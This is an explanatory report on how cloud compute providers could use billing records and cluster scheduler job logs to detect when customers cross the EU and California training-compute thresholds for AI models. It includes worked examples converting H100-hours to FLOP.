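# Cloud Usage Records and the Detection of AI Compute Threshold Crossings

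## Compute thresholds and what a cloud provider can see

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have adopted such thresholds to single out the largest models. Many developers train their models on machines rented from a compute provider, which may be a large cloud such as Amazon Web Services or a specialist such as CoreWeave. The provider keeps records of what it rents out. If a customer has held several thousand chips for some months, how would the provider know whether the customer has passed a threshold?

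Compute thresholds count FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. An accelerator is a chip built to perform many of these operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's H100 GPU or Google's TPU. A node is a computer containing several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of nodes linked to work on one task. During training, a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters. Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer users' requests. Training and inference use the same kinds of chip, and a bill for rented chips looks much the same for both.

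### The thresholds in December 2026

Two thresholds were in force in December 2026, one European and one Californian. The European line is the lower. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act (text of 27 July 2026), creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption places the model in a class with "systemic risk", which brings duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under *Article 52*, in the same European Commission edition, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. (The Act's word for the developer here is "provider", meaning the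 provider of the model. It has nothing to do with compute providers.)

Commission guidelines of July 2025 use a much lower figure, 10^23, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the figure is only indicative, since a model below it may still qualify and a model above it may not.

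California's compute threshold is ten times the European one. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording, but a note in the Senate's current edition of the Act (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Illinois also chose 10^26, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its act takes effect on the same day as New York's, with audit duties following in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, only California's threshold is in effect.

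The federal government has no comparable rule. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has not overridden the state laws either. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), dated November 29, describes a year of attempts to override them, none by statute.

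*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for counting operations. Training compute tracks capability, if imperfectly, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. It rises with cost, so the rule applies to the best-funded firms. Outsiders, including compute providers, can potentially check it without seeing anything proprietary. The study also reports that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers find ways to improve models outside the main training run. The thresholds may therefore change. The Commission can amend the European threshold by delegated act, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting on or before January 1, 2027. A provider that recorded only whether usage crossed the current threshold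 would have little useful data if the threshold changed.

All of these laws impose duties on the developer, so they cover a compute provider only if it trains large models itself, as Google does. Two earlier proposals, a 2024 US Commerce Department rule and California's vetoed bill SB 1047, would have given providers duties of their own.

Provider records still matter because somebody may want to check what a developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The law does leave some room for outside evidence. Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model it learns about by means other than the developer's notice, and the Californian statute directs the Department of Technology, in its yearly review, to aim for definitions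 that parties other than the developer can verify.

### Operations per model, hardware per customer

Statutory thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model, starting with the original training run and, in California and New York, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A cloud provider instead measures a customer's use of rented chips from the start of the rental, including failed experiments, inference for paying users and idle hours. This mismatch is the main difficulty in detecting threshold crossings from usage records, because it can make the provider's count either too high or too low.

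A customer's total compute can far exceed the compute used for any one model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the most detailed account of what providers could contribute to AI regulation. In their example, the same set of accelerators could be used for one large training run, several small ones, or the deployment of a finished model. They conclude that a customer's total is an upper bound on the compute used by any single workload (one computational task, such as training a model).

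That bound holds only for work done on the provider's own machines. A developer might split training between providers, or start in its own data center and rent chips for the last stage. Since later modifications count under the Californian definition, a small rental could push a model over 10^26 if earlier training elsewhere had brought it close. The rental provider's records would show only a small job. A developer that trains in its own data center generates no customer account and perhaps no bill. Heim and colleagues would count this internal supply as compute provision too, so that a firm could not escape a rule by classing its use as internal.

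Usage records show only computing that has already been used, but legal rules can also apply before a model crosses the threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough computing to cross the line. The European notice period can begin when it becomes known that a model will meet the condition. The closest thing to evidence of intent in a provider's files is probably the reservation, a contract for a large block of chips over a set period. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify at about this point, when they commit resources to the main training run. If the developer rents the cluster, the provider sees that commitment being made.

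Even with a perfect log, it would be unclear which operations count toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that the Act's word "cumulative" needs clarification. They recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. That rule would presumably exclude abandoned experiments. Providers still could not settle some harder cases from their own records. One example is using a model to generate training data for another, which is technically inference but is done for training.

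### From hardware to operations

The usual conversion from rented hardware to operations is a product of four terms:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s as its maker states it, L is the duration in seconds, and U is the utilization, the share of the peak rate that the workload achieves. Utilization differs from the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy every second and still reach only a third of its peak rate, because it spends much of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Setting U to 1 gives the compute ceiling, the most compute the hardware could have done.

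A customer with 10,000 H100s for 100 days uses 24 million accelerator-hours (one accelerator-hour is one chip allocated for one hour). Nvidia's stated peak rate for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, is close to 10^15 FLOP/s, so the most compute the customer could have used is 10,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 34 percent utilization, which Heim and colleagues assume in one example, the estimate is 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the customer used all of it to train one model, that model is at nearly three times the European threshold. If the customer split it equally among three models, each took about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and none crossed the threshold, but the bill is the same.

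The provider knows N, the number of chips, because it assigned them. It knows L only as the time the customer held them. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill on-demand nodes in increments ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved nodes by periods of days to months. But a rental may differ in length from a training run, and a reservation continues while the chips are idle.

The provider knows H only partly. It knows which chip it rented out, but the chip's peak rate depends on the number format, which the customer's code determines. Nvidia states that the H100's peak rate is roughly twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. In the example above, the 16-bit ceiling of 8.6 × 10^25 would rule out a crossing of the Californian line on this hardware alone, but the 8-bit ceiling of 1.7 × 10^26 would not.

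Published estimates are sensitive to the same choice. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, those H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and reach 10^26 in about 57 days. Their figures give 10^26 only if each chip peaks at about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The discrepancy is tolerable in a rough illustration, but it could determine whether a customer near the threshold is counted as crossing it.

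The provider must assume a value for U unless it takes measurements from the hardware. Developers of some large models have published enough about their training runs to show which values are realistic.

Providers bill by chip-hours, which can be converted to operations, so Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe total operations as a metric "easily accessible to compute providers". The arithmetic is easy, but it needs a peak rate and a utilization that a bill does not contain, and the result is a total for the customer, not for a model. Billing figures work well for ruling customers out. A customer who has used fewer than about 1.4 million H100-hours cannot have performed 10^25 operations on those chips, even at the 8-bit rate and with perfect utilization. As Heim and colleagues point out, few customers of any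 one provider have access to enough hardware to train a frontier model, so this upper bound would clear nearly all the others without a closer look.

### Five layers of provider data

A provider needs other kinds of data to go beyond the ceiling. Heim and colleagues sort the data that might be available into five layers, from the customer's identity to the contents of the customer's program.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
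|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware configuration, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node | Activity of accelerator cores, use of memory bandwidth | Some do, with existing tools | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
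| Workload contents | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise without access |

The layers supply different parts of the calculation. Billing data gives N, L and the type of chip. Cluster and node data can help estimate U and distinguish training from inference. Identity data ties accounts to a person or company, which matters when one developer holds several accounts. The number format and the identity of the model are in the workload contents, which the provider does not inspect.

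The billing layer is the strongest of the five for this purpose because the provider generates the data and a customer has almost no way to alter it. Providers also collect plenty of identity data, but it is weaker evidence because a customer determined to hide can supply false details. Heim and colleagues suggest that the largest customers might need enhanced checks like those banks make on high-risk clients.

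The evidence for this picture is decent but not deep. Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of a sample of large and small providers and on conversations with them, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. They acknowledge that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, so they infer that accurate internal records exist because providers could hardly bill or maintain their clusters without them. This inference is reasonable for billing data but weaker for node-level data, since they say only that some providers collect it. Ansari rates monitoring through billing records and metadata as "currently deployable", but the rating relies on the same work by Heim and colleagues and adds little independent confirmation. The main limitation Ansari stresses is that each provider's records cover only its own machines,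 not another provider's or hardware that a developer owns.

Providers deliberately stay out of the last layer, customers' valuable code and data, which they agree not to access without permission unless the health of the cluster or a legal order requires it. The boundary is not sharp, because some node-level readings could also expose details of a customer's data. Heim and colleagues see a possible solution in confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove a fact about a workload, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the code or data. Some current processors, including the H100, already have such areas. As of 2024, when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated the technique for this use in a working data center.

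## Billing records of rented accelerators and hours

Cloud providers produce an invoice and a usage file for each customer. The invoice states what the customer owes for the month. The usage file breaks the month into separate charges, each with a quantity and a period, and can have hundreds of thousands of rows for a large customer. Accounts departments cannot always match the lines of an invoice to usage records, according to the FinOps Foundation (2026), an industry group that maintains a common format for cloud bills. Anyone counting accelerator-hours needs the usage file, because an invoice may contain little more than sums of money.

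Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides customers with a usage file called the Cost and Usage Report. Customers can choose hourly rows and a separate row for each machine. AWS's own metering records must be at least as detailed.

### From rows to accelerator-hours

AWS's *Line item details* and AWS's *Product details* describe more than a hundred columns between them. Nine matter for counting compute.

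| Column | Content | Use in the count |
|---|---|---|
| UsageAccountId | The account that used the machine | Ties the hours to a customer |
| instanceType | The type of machine | Identifies the model of chip |
| gpu | The number of GPUs in the machine | Converts machine-hours to accelerator-hours |
| UsageAmount | The quantity, in machine-hours for a rented machine | Supplies the hours |
| UsageStartDate and UsageEndDate | The start and end of the period | Place the hours in time |
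| region | The geographical area of the data center | Narrows down which machines could have worked together |
| ResourceId (optional) | The identifier of the individual machine | Helps avoid counting a machine twice |
| LineItemType | The kind of charge | Separates use from fees and discounts |

Suppose a customer runs 500 of AWS's p5.48xlarge machines, which have eight H100s each, for a full day. If the billing file has one row per machine per hour, the day adds 12,000 rows, each with a UsageAmount of 1. That is 12,000 machine-hours, or 96,000 accelerator-hours. Providers already do similar calculations for commercial reasons. Microsoft, for example, calculates core-hours for licensing discount reports by multiplying the number of virtual processor cores in a machine by the quantity of use.

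The multiplication gives too high a total if a machine has only part of a chip and the count treats it as a whole one. AWS's *GpuDeviceInfo*, a reference table of the GPUs in each machine type, has a field for each GPU's size as a fraction of a full one. The error hardly matters for large training runs, which use whole machines.

Other providers have similar files. The FinOps Foundation's common format, FOCUS, gives the same names to the same columns across providers. AWS offers its data in version 1.2 of the format, according to the FinOps Foundation (2025), and Microsoft does the same for Azure. So does Nebius, a specialist GPU cloud, whose *Usage data conformance with FOCUS* lists the remaining gaps. But under FOCUS each provider chooses its own unit of use (FinOps Foundation, *Consumed Unit*), so one file might count machine-hours and another GPU-hours. Anyone adding up a customer's use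 across providers would still have to convert each file separately.

### What each way of buying leaves on the bill

On-demand rental is the easiest type to count. AWS marks these rows "Usage" and records the time the machine was running, so a machine that ran for 15 minutes adds 0.25 hours. Spot rental, in which the provider sells spare capacity cheaply and can take it back, is also recorded in hours. The machine type of a spot rental may be harder to find, because AWS bases its pricing columns on a price list that omits spot machines. An analyst could instead read it from the usage code. For example, "USW2-BoxUsage:m2.2xlarge" contains both the region and the machine type.

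Long-term discounts change the recorded cost of computing but not the recorded hours. A customer who commits to one to three years of use can buy Reserved Instances, a discount that AWS applies to matching machines. The hours on those machines then appear as "DiscountedUsage" at a rate of zero, with the payment in separate fee rows. Under a Savings Plan, a similar commitment, each row of covered use has a second row that cancels its cost. The count of hours should therefore include on-demand, discounted and covered use, and exclude the fees and the cancelling rows. An estimate based on cost could miss months of computing recorded at zero cost.

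Under a capacity reservation, the provider holds machines for a customer whether or not the customer starts them, so adding up the billing records can count the same machine-hours twice. In an example from AWS's *Monitoring your On-Demand capacity reservations*, a customer reserves ten machines for an hour and starts two. The billing file then lists 10 machine-hours of "Reservation", 2 of "BoxUsage" and 8 of "UnusedBox". Adding all three gives 20, twice what the reservation could supply. The customer used only the 2 machine-hours of "BoxUsage", because the other eight machines ran nothing for it.

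Newer files make this mistake easier to avoid. In November 2025 AWS (2025) began labelling rows Reserved, Used or Unused, by hour and by machine, except in its China and US government regions. AWS's *Capacity reservation columns* also separates ordinary reservations from Capacity Blocks for ML, which are reservations for machine learning. FOCUS also has a column for used and unused reservations, defined in the FinOps Foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status*, but Nebius lists capacity reservations as unsupported in its own file. "Used" means only that the customer started a machine in the reserved slot, so a machine that waits all day for work produces the same rows as one that trains all day.

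Billing records can be even less complete for dedicated clusters. If a customer rents a whole cluster for a fixed monthly fee, the bill may list only that fee and no hours. AWS warns that certain subscription charges have a UsageAmount of 0. To calculate chip-hours, the provider then has to take the number of chips from the contract or its own inventory and multiply it by the length of the rental.

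The customers most likely to cross a threshold may well buy through negotiated deals. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, reported that a customer who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, which in many cases designed the cluster for that customer. The standard usage file may therefore be least informative about the largest customers, although the provider knows them best in other ways.

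With a managed service, the provider runs some of the software as well as the hardware. The bill for SageMaker, the AWS service for building and running models, still includes a GPU count. It also has a column for the feature in use, such as "Notebook" for interactive development or "Hosting" for a model the customer has deployed for inference. This column is one of the few direct signs on a bill of what the chips were used for.

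Billing records do not list accelerator-hours when the provider charges by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The provider decides which machines process the tokens and which customers share those machines. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) describes companies struggling to apply consistent financial controls to token charges and GPU clusters, which existing billing frameworks were not built for. The next version of FOCUS, which TechTarget reported was due in December 2026, is meant to cover token pricing, but even a perfect record of tokens would not show how many chips processed them.

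This loss is small for training thresholds because most use of such services is inference. Heim and colleagues also exclude providers of ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. However, a developer might fine-tune a model through a service that charges by the token, and California counts that compute toward the model's total. The developer might also buy tokens to generate training data, but it is unclear whether that compute counts.

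When compute is resold, billing records still show the hours but not who used them. The LegalEntity column in the AWS file identifies the seller of record, such as the Indian company that resells AWS services in India, but no column identifies the customer's own customers. If a firm rents 5,000 H100s and sublets them to fifty startups, the bill shows only the firm. A developer could also rent from several resellers, which would scatter its hours among their accounts. Egan and Heim suggest that providers should, where relevant, investigate the details of anyone subletting their compute.

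### The argument that billing data is enough

Egan and Heim argued for using billing data because providers already charge for chip-hours. They pointed out that the contract often fixes the amount of compute in advance. When a customer buys more over time, the provider can keep a running total and check the customer's identity before the total reaches the threshold.

Two months later, Heim and Egan turned their idea into a procedure, proposing warnings at set levels, such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They also noted that customers do not usually share an accelerator, so a billed hour is normally an hour of a whole chip.

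By then they had also narrowed their claim. They described the result as the maximum FLOP available to a customer and as a "first filter" for finding large users, because the customer may not have used it all on one training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues, a larger group that includes both of them, called this quantity a "theoretical compute budget" and considered it useful mainly as an upper limit.

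The budget is an estimate rather than an upper limit because it assumes an average utilization, and a customer whose code runs more efficiently than that will exceed it. At 34 percent utilization, the figure Heim and colleagues use elsewhere, 5 million H100-hours yield about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. At 60 percent, the same hours yield 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. A provider that wants to rule out a crossing has to use the compute ceiling instead.

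### The compute ceiling in H100-hours

The H100's peak rate in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, is 989 trillion FLOP/s. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one H100-hour can hold at most:

989 × 10^12 × 3,600 ≈ 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP

Dividing 10^25 by this number gives 2.8 million H100-hours, the minimum a customer would need to reach the European threshold using 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips achieve only part of their peak rate, the customer needs proportionally more hours. All the hours in the table are calculated this way rather than taken from published figures, and those for 8-bit arithmetic use a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s.

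| Utilization | 10^25 FLOP, 16-bit | 10^25 FLOP, 8-bit | 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million | 28 million | 14 million |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 2.3 million | 47 million | 23 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 3.5 million | 70 million | 35 million |
| 20% | 14 million | 7.0 million | 140 million | 70 million |

The customer with 500 machines uses 96,000 H100-hours a day. In 16-bit arithmetic, it would need at least 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 73 days at 40 percent utilization.

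The faster 8-bit format halves every figure. The bill does not show which format was used, so a provider that wants to be certain has to use the 8-bit columns. California's threshold also counts integer operations, but this does not lower the floor further, because the H100 has the same peak rate for 8-bit integers as for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, but this applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. The rate of 989 trillion is for dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing. An analyst who used the higher rate for dense calculations would calculate half the correct number of hours. The hours also apply only to the H100. If a customer uses several kinds of chip, the provider has to multiply the hours on each by that chip's peak rate and add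 the results.

Heim and Egan estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. That minimum equals 69 million H100-hours, within 2 percent of the table's 70 million.

Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million H100-hours. This already looked too high against a rounded peak rate, and it does not fit the table either. At their 34 percent utilization, 83 million H100-hours would be enough, or about 38,000 chips for the same 90 days.

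Heim and colleagues do not show their calculation, so any explanation is a guess. The most likely one is that they calculated the number of chips for a 60-day run. At 34 percent utilization, such a run needs about 57,000 H100s, which rounds to 60,000, and Heim and Egan had used 60 days the year before. Two other explanations fit less well. They may have assumed the slower PCIe version of the H100, with a peak of about 756 trillion FLOP/s, but that gives only 50,000 chips. Or they may have allowed for interruptions, but the customer would then have to lose more than a third of the rental to them. If the error is in the duration, the estimate overstates the hours needed by about half, and a provider that used it as a cutoff would miss customers who had crossed the threshold.

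### Ruling a crossing out

A customer whose total hours fall below the 8-bit floor can be ruled out only if that total is complete. Because the thresholds are cumulative, it must include hours on any cluster rented for a flat fee, hours from any linked accounts, and hours from every month in which the model was in training. For past months, AWS can fill a new file with up to 36 months of a customer's usage history.

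The number of customers this test would clear depends on the threshold. Heim and Egan expected billing data to single out very few, because a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million at $5 per GPU-hour and fewer than a dozen organizations trained at that scale. Their estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. At the same price, the strict minimum of 14 million hours would cost only $70 million, and the minimum for the European threshold would cost $7 million. Far more companies can spend $7 million on GPUs than $350 million. The test would still clear the great majority of a provider's customers, but at the European threshold it would leave many more to check further than Heim and Egan expected.

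Billing data cannot establish a threshold crossing, because one large run, many small ones, inference and idle chips can all produce the same bill. Some fields still make one explanation more likely than another. Heim and Egan point out that large training runs need many chips with fast connections in one cluster, whereas a company can spread inference over several data centers. Hours spread over five regions are therefore weaker evidence of a single run than the same hours in one region. According to Heim and colleagues, providers also meter and sometimes charge for the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and the amount and timing can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run. But a bill for rented machines does not record which program ran on them, so the provider cannot use it to divide a customer's hours among separate training runs.

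## Job records kept by cluster schedulers

A scheduler is software that shares a cluster among its users. A user submits a job, which is one run of a program, and requests a number of nodes or accelerators and usually a time limit. The scheduler queues the job until enough machines are free, then assigns them, starts the program and logs how it ended. Because the log has a separate record for each job, anyone who has it can divide a customer's accelerator-hours among the programs that used them, which a bill does not allow.

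Slurm, a free scheduler common on research clusters, has public documentation for the fields in its records. Many companies, including Alibaba, use Kubernetes in a similar way to run programs packaged in containers.

### What a Slurm record contains

Administrators and users look up past Slurm jobs with the `sacct` command. Its manual page, *sacct*, from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists more than a hundred fields, only a few of which are needed to count accelerator-hours.

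| Field | Content | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | The number of the job | Slurm |
| SLUID | An identifier for one run of the job, which changes at every restart | Slurm |
| Restarts | How many times the job has restarted | Slurm |
| User | The person who ran the job | The cluster's list of users |
| Account | The project or group that the job counts against | The user, within limits the administrator can enforce |
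| AllocTRES | The resources allocated to the job, such as GPUs | Slurm |
| NodeList | The nodes assigned to the job | Slurm |
| Start, End, Elapsed | When the job ran and for how long | Slurm |
| State, ExitCode | How the job ended, for example COMPLETED, FAILED, TIMEOUT or NODE_FAIL | Slurm and the user's program |
| JobName | A label | The user |
| WorkDir, SubmitLine | The directory the job ran in and the command that submitted it | The user |

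A job's accelerator-hours are the number of accelerators in AllocTRES multiplied by Elapsed, so a job that holds 64 GPUs for 10 hours uses 640. Adding up all jobs with the same Account gives the total for a project. An account here is a heading for charging use, not a login. *Slurm accounting*, from the physics department of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU Physics), which runs its own Slurm cluster, notes that Slurm's documentation never formally defines the term. The reliability of the Account field depends on the cluster's settings. An administrator can make Slurm reject jobs from users who have no registered link to the account, but this check is off by default, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*.

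Several defaults can make the sum wrong. Without further options, sacct covers only the cluster on which the auditor runs it and only the period since midnight. It also lists each job's steps below the job, so adding every line counts the same hours twice. A job that runs from one month into the next appears in full in both monthly totals unless the auditor sets sacct to cut it off at the boundary. Some administrators configure a resource so that jobs do not use it up, and AllocTRES then shows zero for it. If that resource is GPUs, the auditor has to multiply the number of nodes in NodeList by the number of GPUs in each.

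The time limit requested for a job is not a reliable substitute for Elapsed, the job's actual run time. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, examined 7,399 jobs on a Slurm cluster at Princeton University and found that only about 20 percent of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual times.

### One training run in several records

Hardware failures and time limits can split one training run into several records. Developers prepare for these interruptions by saving checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. At Princeton, 34 percent of jobs ended by reaching their time limit, including some checkpointed jobs that users had meant to run until then.

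Suppose a customer trains one model on 500 nodes with eight H100s each. After 160 hours a node fails, and Slurm automatically restarts the job under the same job number. The second run ends when it reaches the cluster's seven-day limit. The user submits a new job to continue from the last checkpoint, but the program crashes. The user then finishes the training with another job, which runs on 480 nodes under a different name. All the values are invented.

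| Run | JobID | JobName | Nodes | Start | Elapsed | State | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7001 | main-run | 500 | 1 March, 00:00 | 160 hours | NODE_FAIL | 640,000 |
| 2 | 7001 | main-run | 500 | 7 March, 18:00 | 168 hours | TIMEOUT | 672,000 |
| 3 | 7040 | main-run | 500 | 14 March, 20:00 | 90 hours | FAILED | 360,000 |
| 4 | 7052 | test3 | 480 | 18 March, 20:00 | 75 hours | COMPLETED | 288,000 |

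The four runs total 1.96 million H100-hours, which is above the floor of 1.4 million for the European threshold, so the auditor cannot rule out a crossing. No single run exceeds 1.4 million hours, so an auditor who checked each record separately would have cleared the customer. A crossing is still unlikely, because in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization the whole training run would have taken about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

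The auditor could make the same mistake by using sacct with its default settings. When several records share a job number, sacct normally shows only the latest, so run 1 would be missing. The total would then be 1.32 million hours, below the minimum. Turning on the option to show duplicate records would include run 1.

Runs 1 and 2 are easy to join because they have the same JobID. The SLUID distinguishes them, and the Restarts field shows that the second run is a restart. The auditor should still compare the dates, because Slurm reuses JobIDs after reaching a maximum, so two unrelated jobs may have the same one. The OriginalSLUID field links the records of a job that changed size while running, but it cannot link these two runs because it changes at a restart.

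Runs 3 and 4 have new job numbers, and no field identifies them as continuations of earlier jobs. The auditor has to infer the connection from the user, the account, the working directory, the large overlap in nodes and the gaps of only a few hours. Slurm can store the script that started each job if the administrator turns this on. The script may well include the name of the checkpoint that the job loaded, which would be much better evidence than a matching job name.

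Users can choose many of these values freely. Besides the job name, they can attach a "wckey", which SchedMD describes as an arbitrary string for grouping work across accounts. Such labels are useful as long as users have no reason to mislead. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) sorted jobs at a university into training, inference and other work by searching the job records for keywords, but they intended only a coarse grouping. A developer who wanted to hide a long training run could submit each job under a new name and from a different user's login.

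The nodes and times are harder to disguise because Slurm records them itself. In the example, they suggest that run 4 continues run 3 despite the new name. But a customer who ran four unrelated experiments one after another would leave the same pattern.

Records that nobody has falsified may still fail to match across tables. Meiyi Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, tried to match 77.8 million execution records from Alibaba with a second table of their scheduling delays. Only 47.1 percent matched, and these covered 58.8 percent of the GPU-hours. Most of the gap came from about the first 108 days of the 185-day period. From day 110, the matched records covered more than 99.999 percent of GPU-hours. The change apparently came from data collection rather than from how people used the cluster. Li discarded the poorly matched months for the analysis of delays, but an auditor who needs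 a cumulative total could not simply do the same.

### Who runs the scheduler

Whoever runs the scheduler decides whether it keeps job records. In Slurm, the administrator can switch them off with the "nojobs" setting and chooses when to delete old ones. Slurm can also lose records by accident. If the accounting database is unavailable, it queues new records but starts dropping them once the queue is full.

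A university or national computing center normally runs the scheduler and has the log, so it knows which user ran which job on which machines, as well as how many machines were in use. The database need not be on the machines that run users' jobs. DTU Physics' *Slurm database* places its configuration on a database or head node, not on the compute nodes.

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement inside Alibaba, where dozens of departments rent computing from a shared cluster. Alibaba schedules the jobs with its own version of Kubernetes and allocates and bills for resources according to what each job requests, so the operator has both a bill and a job record for the same work. Users supply the type of job and model, so "training" in the record is the user's description. The cluster also excludes pre-training of the largest models, which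 typically takes place on dedicated clusters. A provider that runs a shared scheduler may therefore have good records of ordinary jobs but no records of the training runs most likely to cross a threshold.

A customer that rents bare machines from a cloud usually installs its own scheduler and keeps the job log. The provider knows only which machines the customer had and for how long. If the customer in the example kept all 500 machines from the start of run 1 to the end of run 4, the provider would have billed it for about 2.01 million H100-hours.

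To divide those hours among the four runs, the provider would have to ask the customer for the job log, which a customer with full control of the database could alter first. The provider can partly check the log against the bill, since the jobs cannot have used more hours than the customer rented, and a large shortfall needs an explanation. In the example, the pauses between runs and the 20 unused nodes account for the 52,000 billed hours that the log does not cover. If the customer had deleted run 2, the log would show 4,000 H100s idle for a week, which would have cost about $3.4 million at $5 per GPU-hour. This check would not expose a customer who left the run in the log but relabeled it as inference.

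With a managed service, the provider operates some of the cluster software, but the customer may still produce the job-level reports. One example is HyperPod, the part of Amazon's SageMaker service for large clusters. AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* describes two kinds of report for HyperPod clusters that use Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. A summary report gives each team's hours on GPUs, CPUs and Amazon's own AI chips, and separates hours within the team's quota from hours borrowed from idle capacity. A detailed report breaks the hours down by task and includes tasks that the cluster stopped to make room for others.

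HyperPod identifies a team by its namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes cluster. The reports cover every namespace, including those created outside HyperPod's quota system, so a team cannot avoid being reported by creating a new namespace. But the customer decides how to divide work into teams and tasks. If two teams each ran part of the same training run, someone would still have to join their tasks, as in the Slurm example.

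The cluster's administrator sets up the reporting and generates the files with a script from AWS. The reports cover up to 180 days by default, which the administrator can extend. In AWS's example, the administrator uses a report to charge a team for 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its quota and 30 borrowed. The reports are therefore a tool for the customer's internal accounting. AWS may well have other logs from running the service, but its guide does not mention AWS using the reports.

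Under a reporting rule that covered only providers, a regulator would therefore get job records from providers that run the scheduler and only machine-hours from those whose customers run it. To get job records for customers who rent bare machines, the regulator would have to require the customers to supply them or make providers demand the logs in their contracts.

### Accelerators allocated and accelerators used

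Job records show the accelerators allocated to a job, whether or not the job uses them. Lei and colleagues measured the difference between allocation and use by combining Slurm records with readings taken every second from 756 GPUs at a university from February 4 to March 7, 2026. For jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs were active for 61 percent of the allocated time. For another 15 percent, a program was loaded but did almost nothing, often because it was waiting for data. For the remaining 24 percent, no program was on the GPU, as can happen when a job spends its first hours downloading a model.

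"Active" is defined loosely here. A GPU qualified if its computing or memory activity rose above 5 percent of capacity, or if it was sending or receiving enough data. Most other studies report the average share of a GPU's processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), that are busy. Neither measure is the kind of utilization needed to count FLOP.

The largest recent trace comes from Alibaba. Li and colleagues analyzed six months of data from 2025, covering 155,410 GPUs and 14 million jobs. A new way of lending idle capacity to low-priority jobs raised the share of GPUs allocated from 68 to 93 percent. However, allocated GPUs were not necessarily heavily used. Median SM activity was only 6 percent for online inference, which serves users in real time and makes up more than half of the workload. Companies reserve spare capacity for busy hours and failures, and large generative models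 often fill a GPU's memory while leaving most of its computing power unused.

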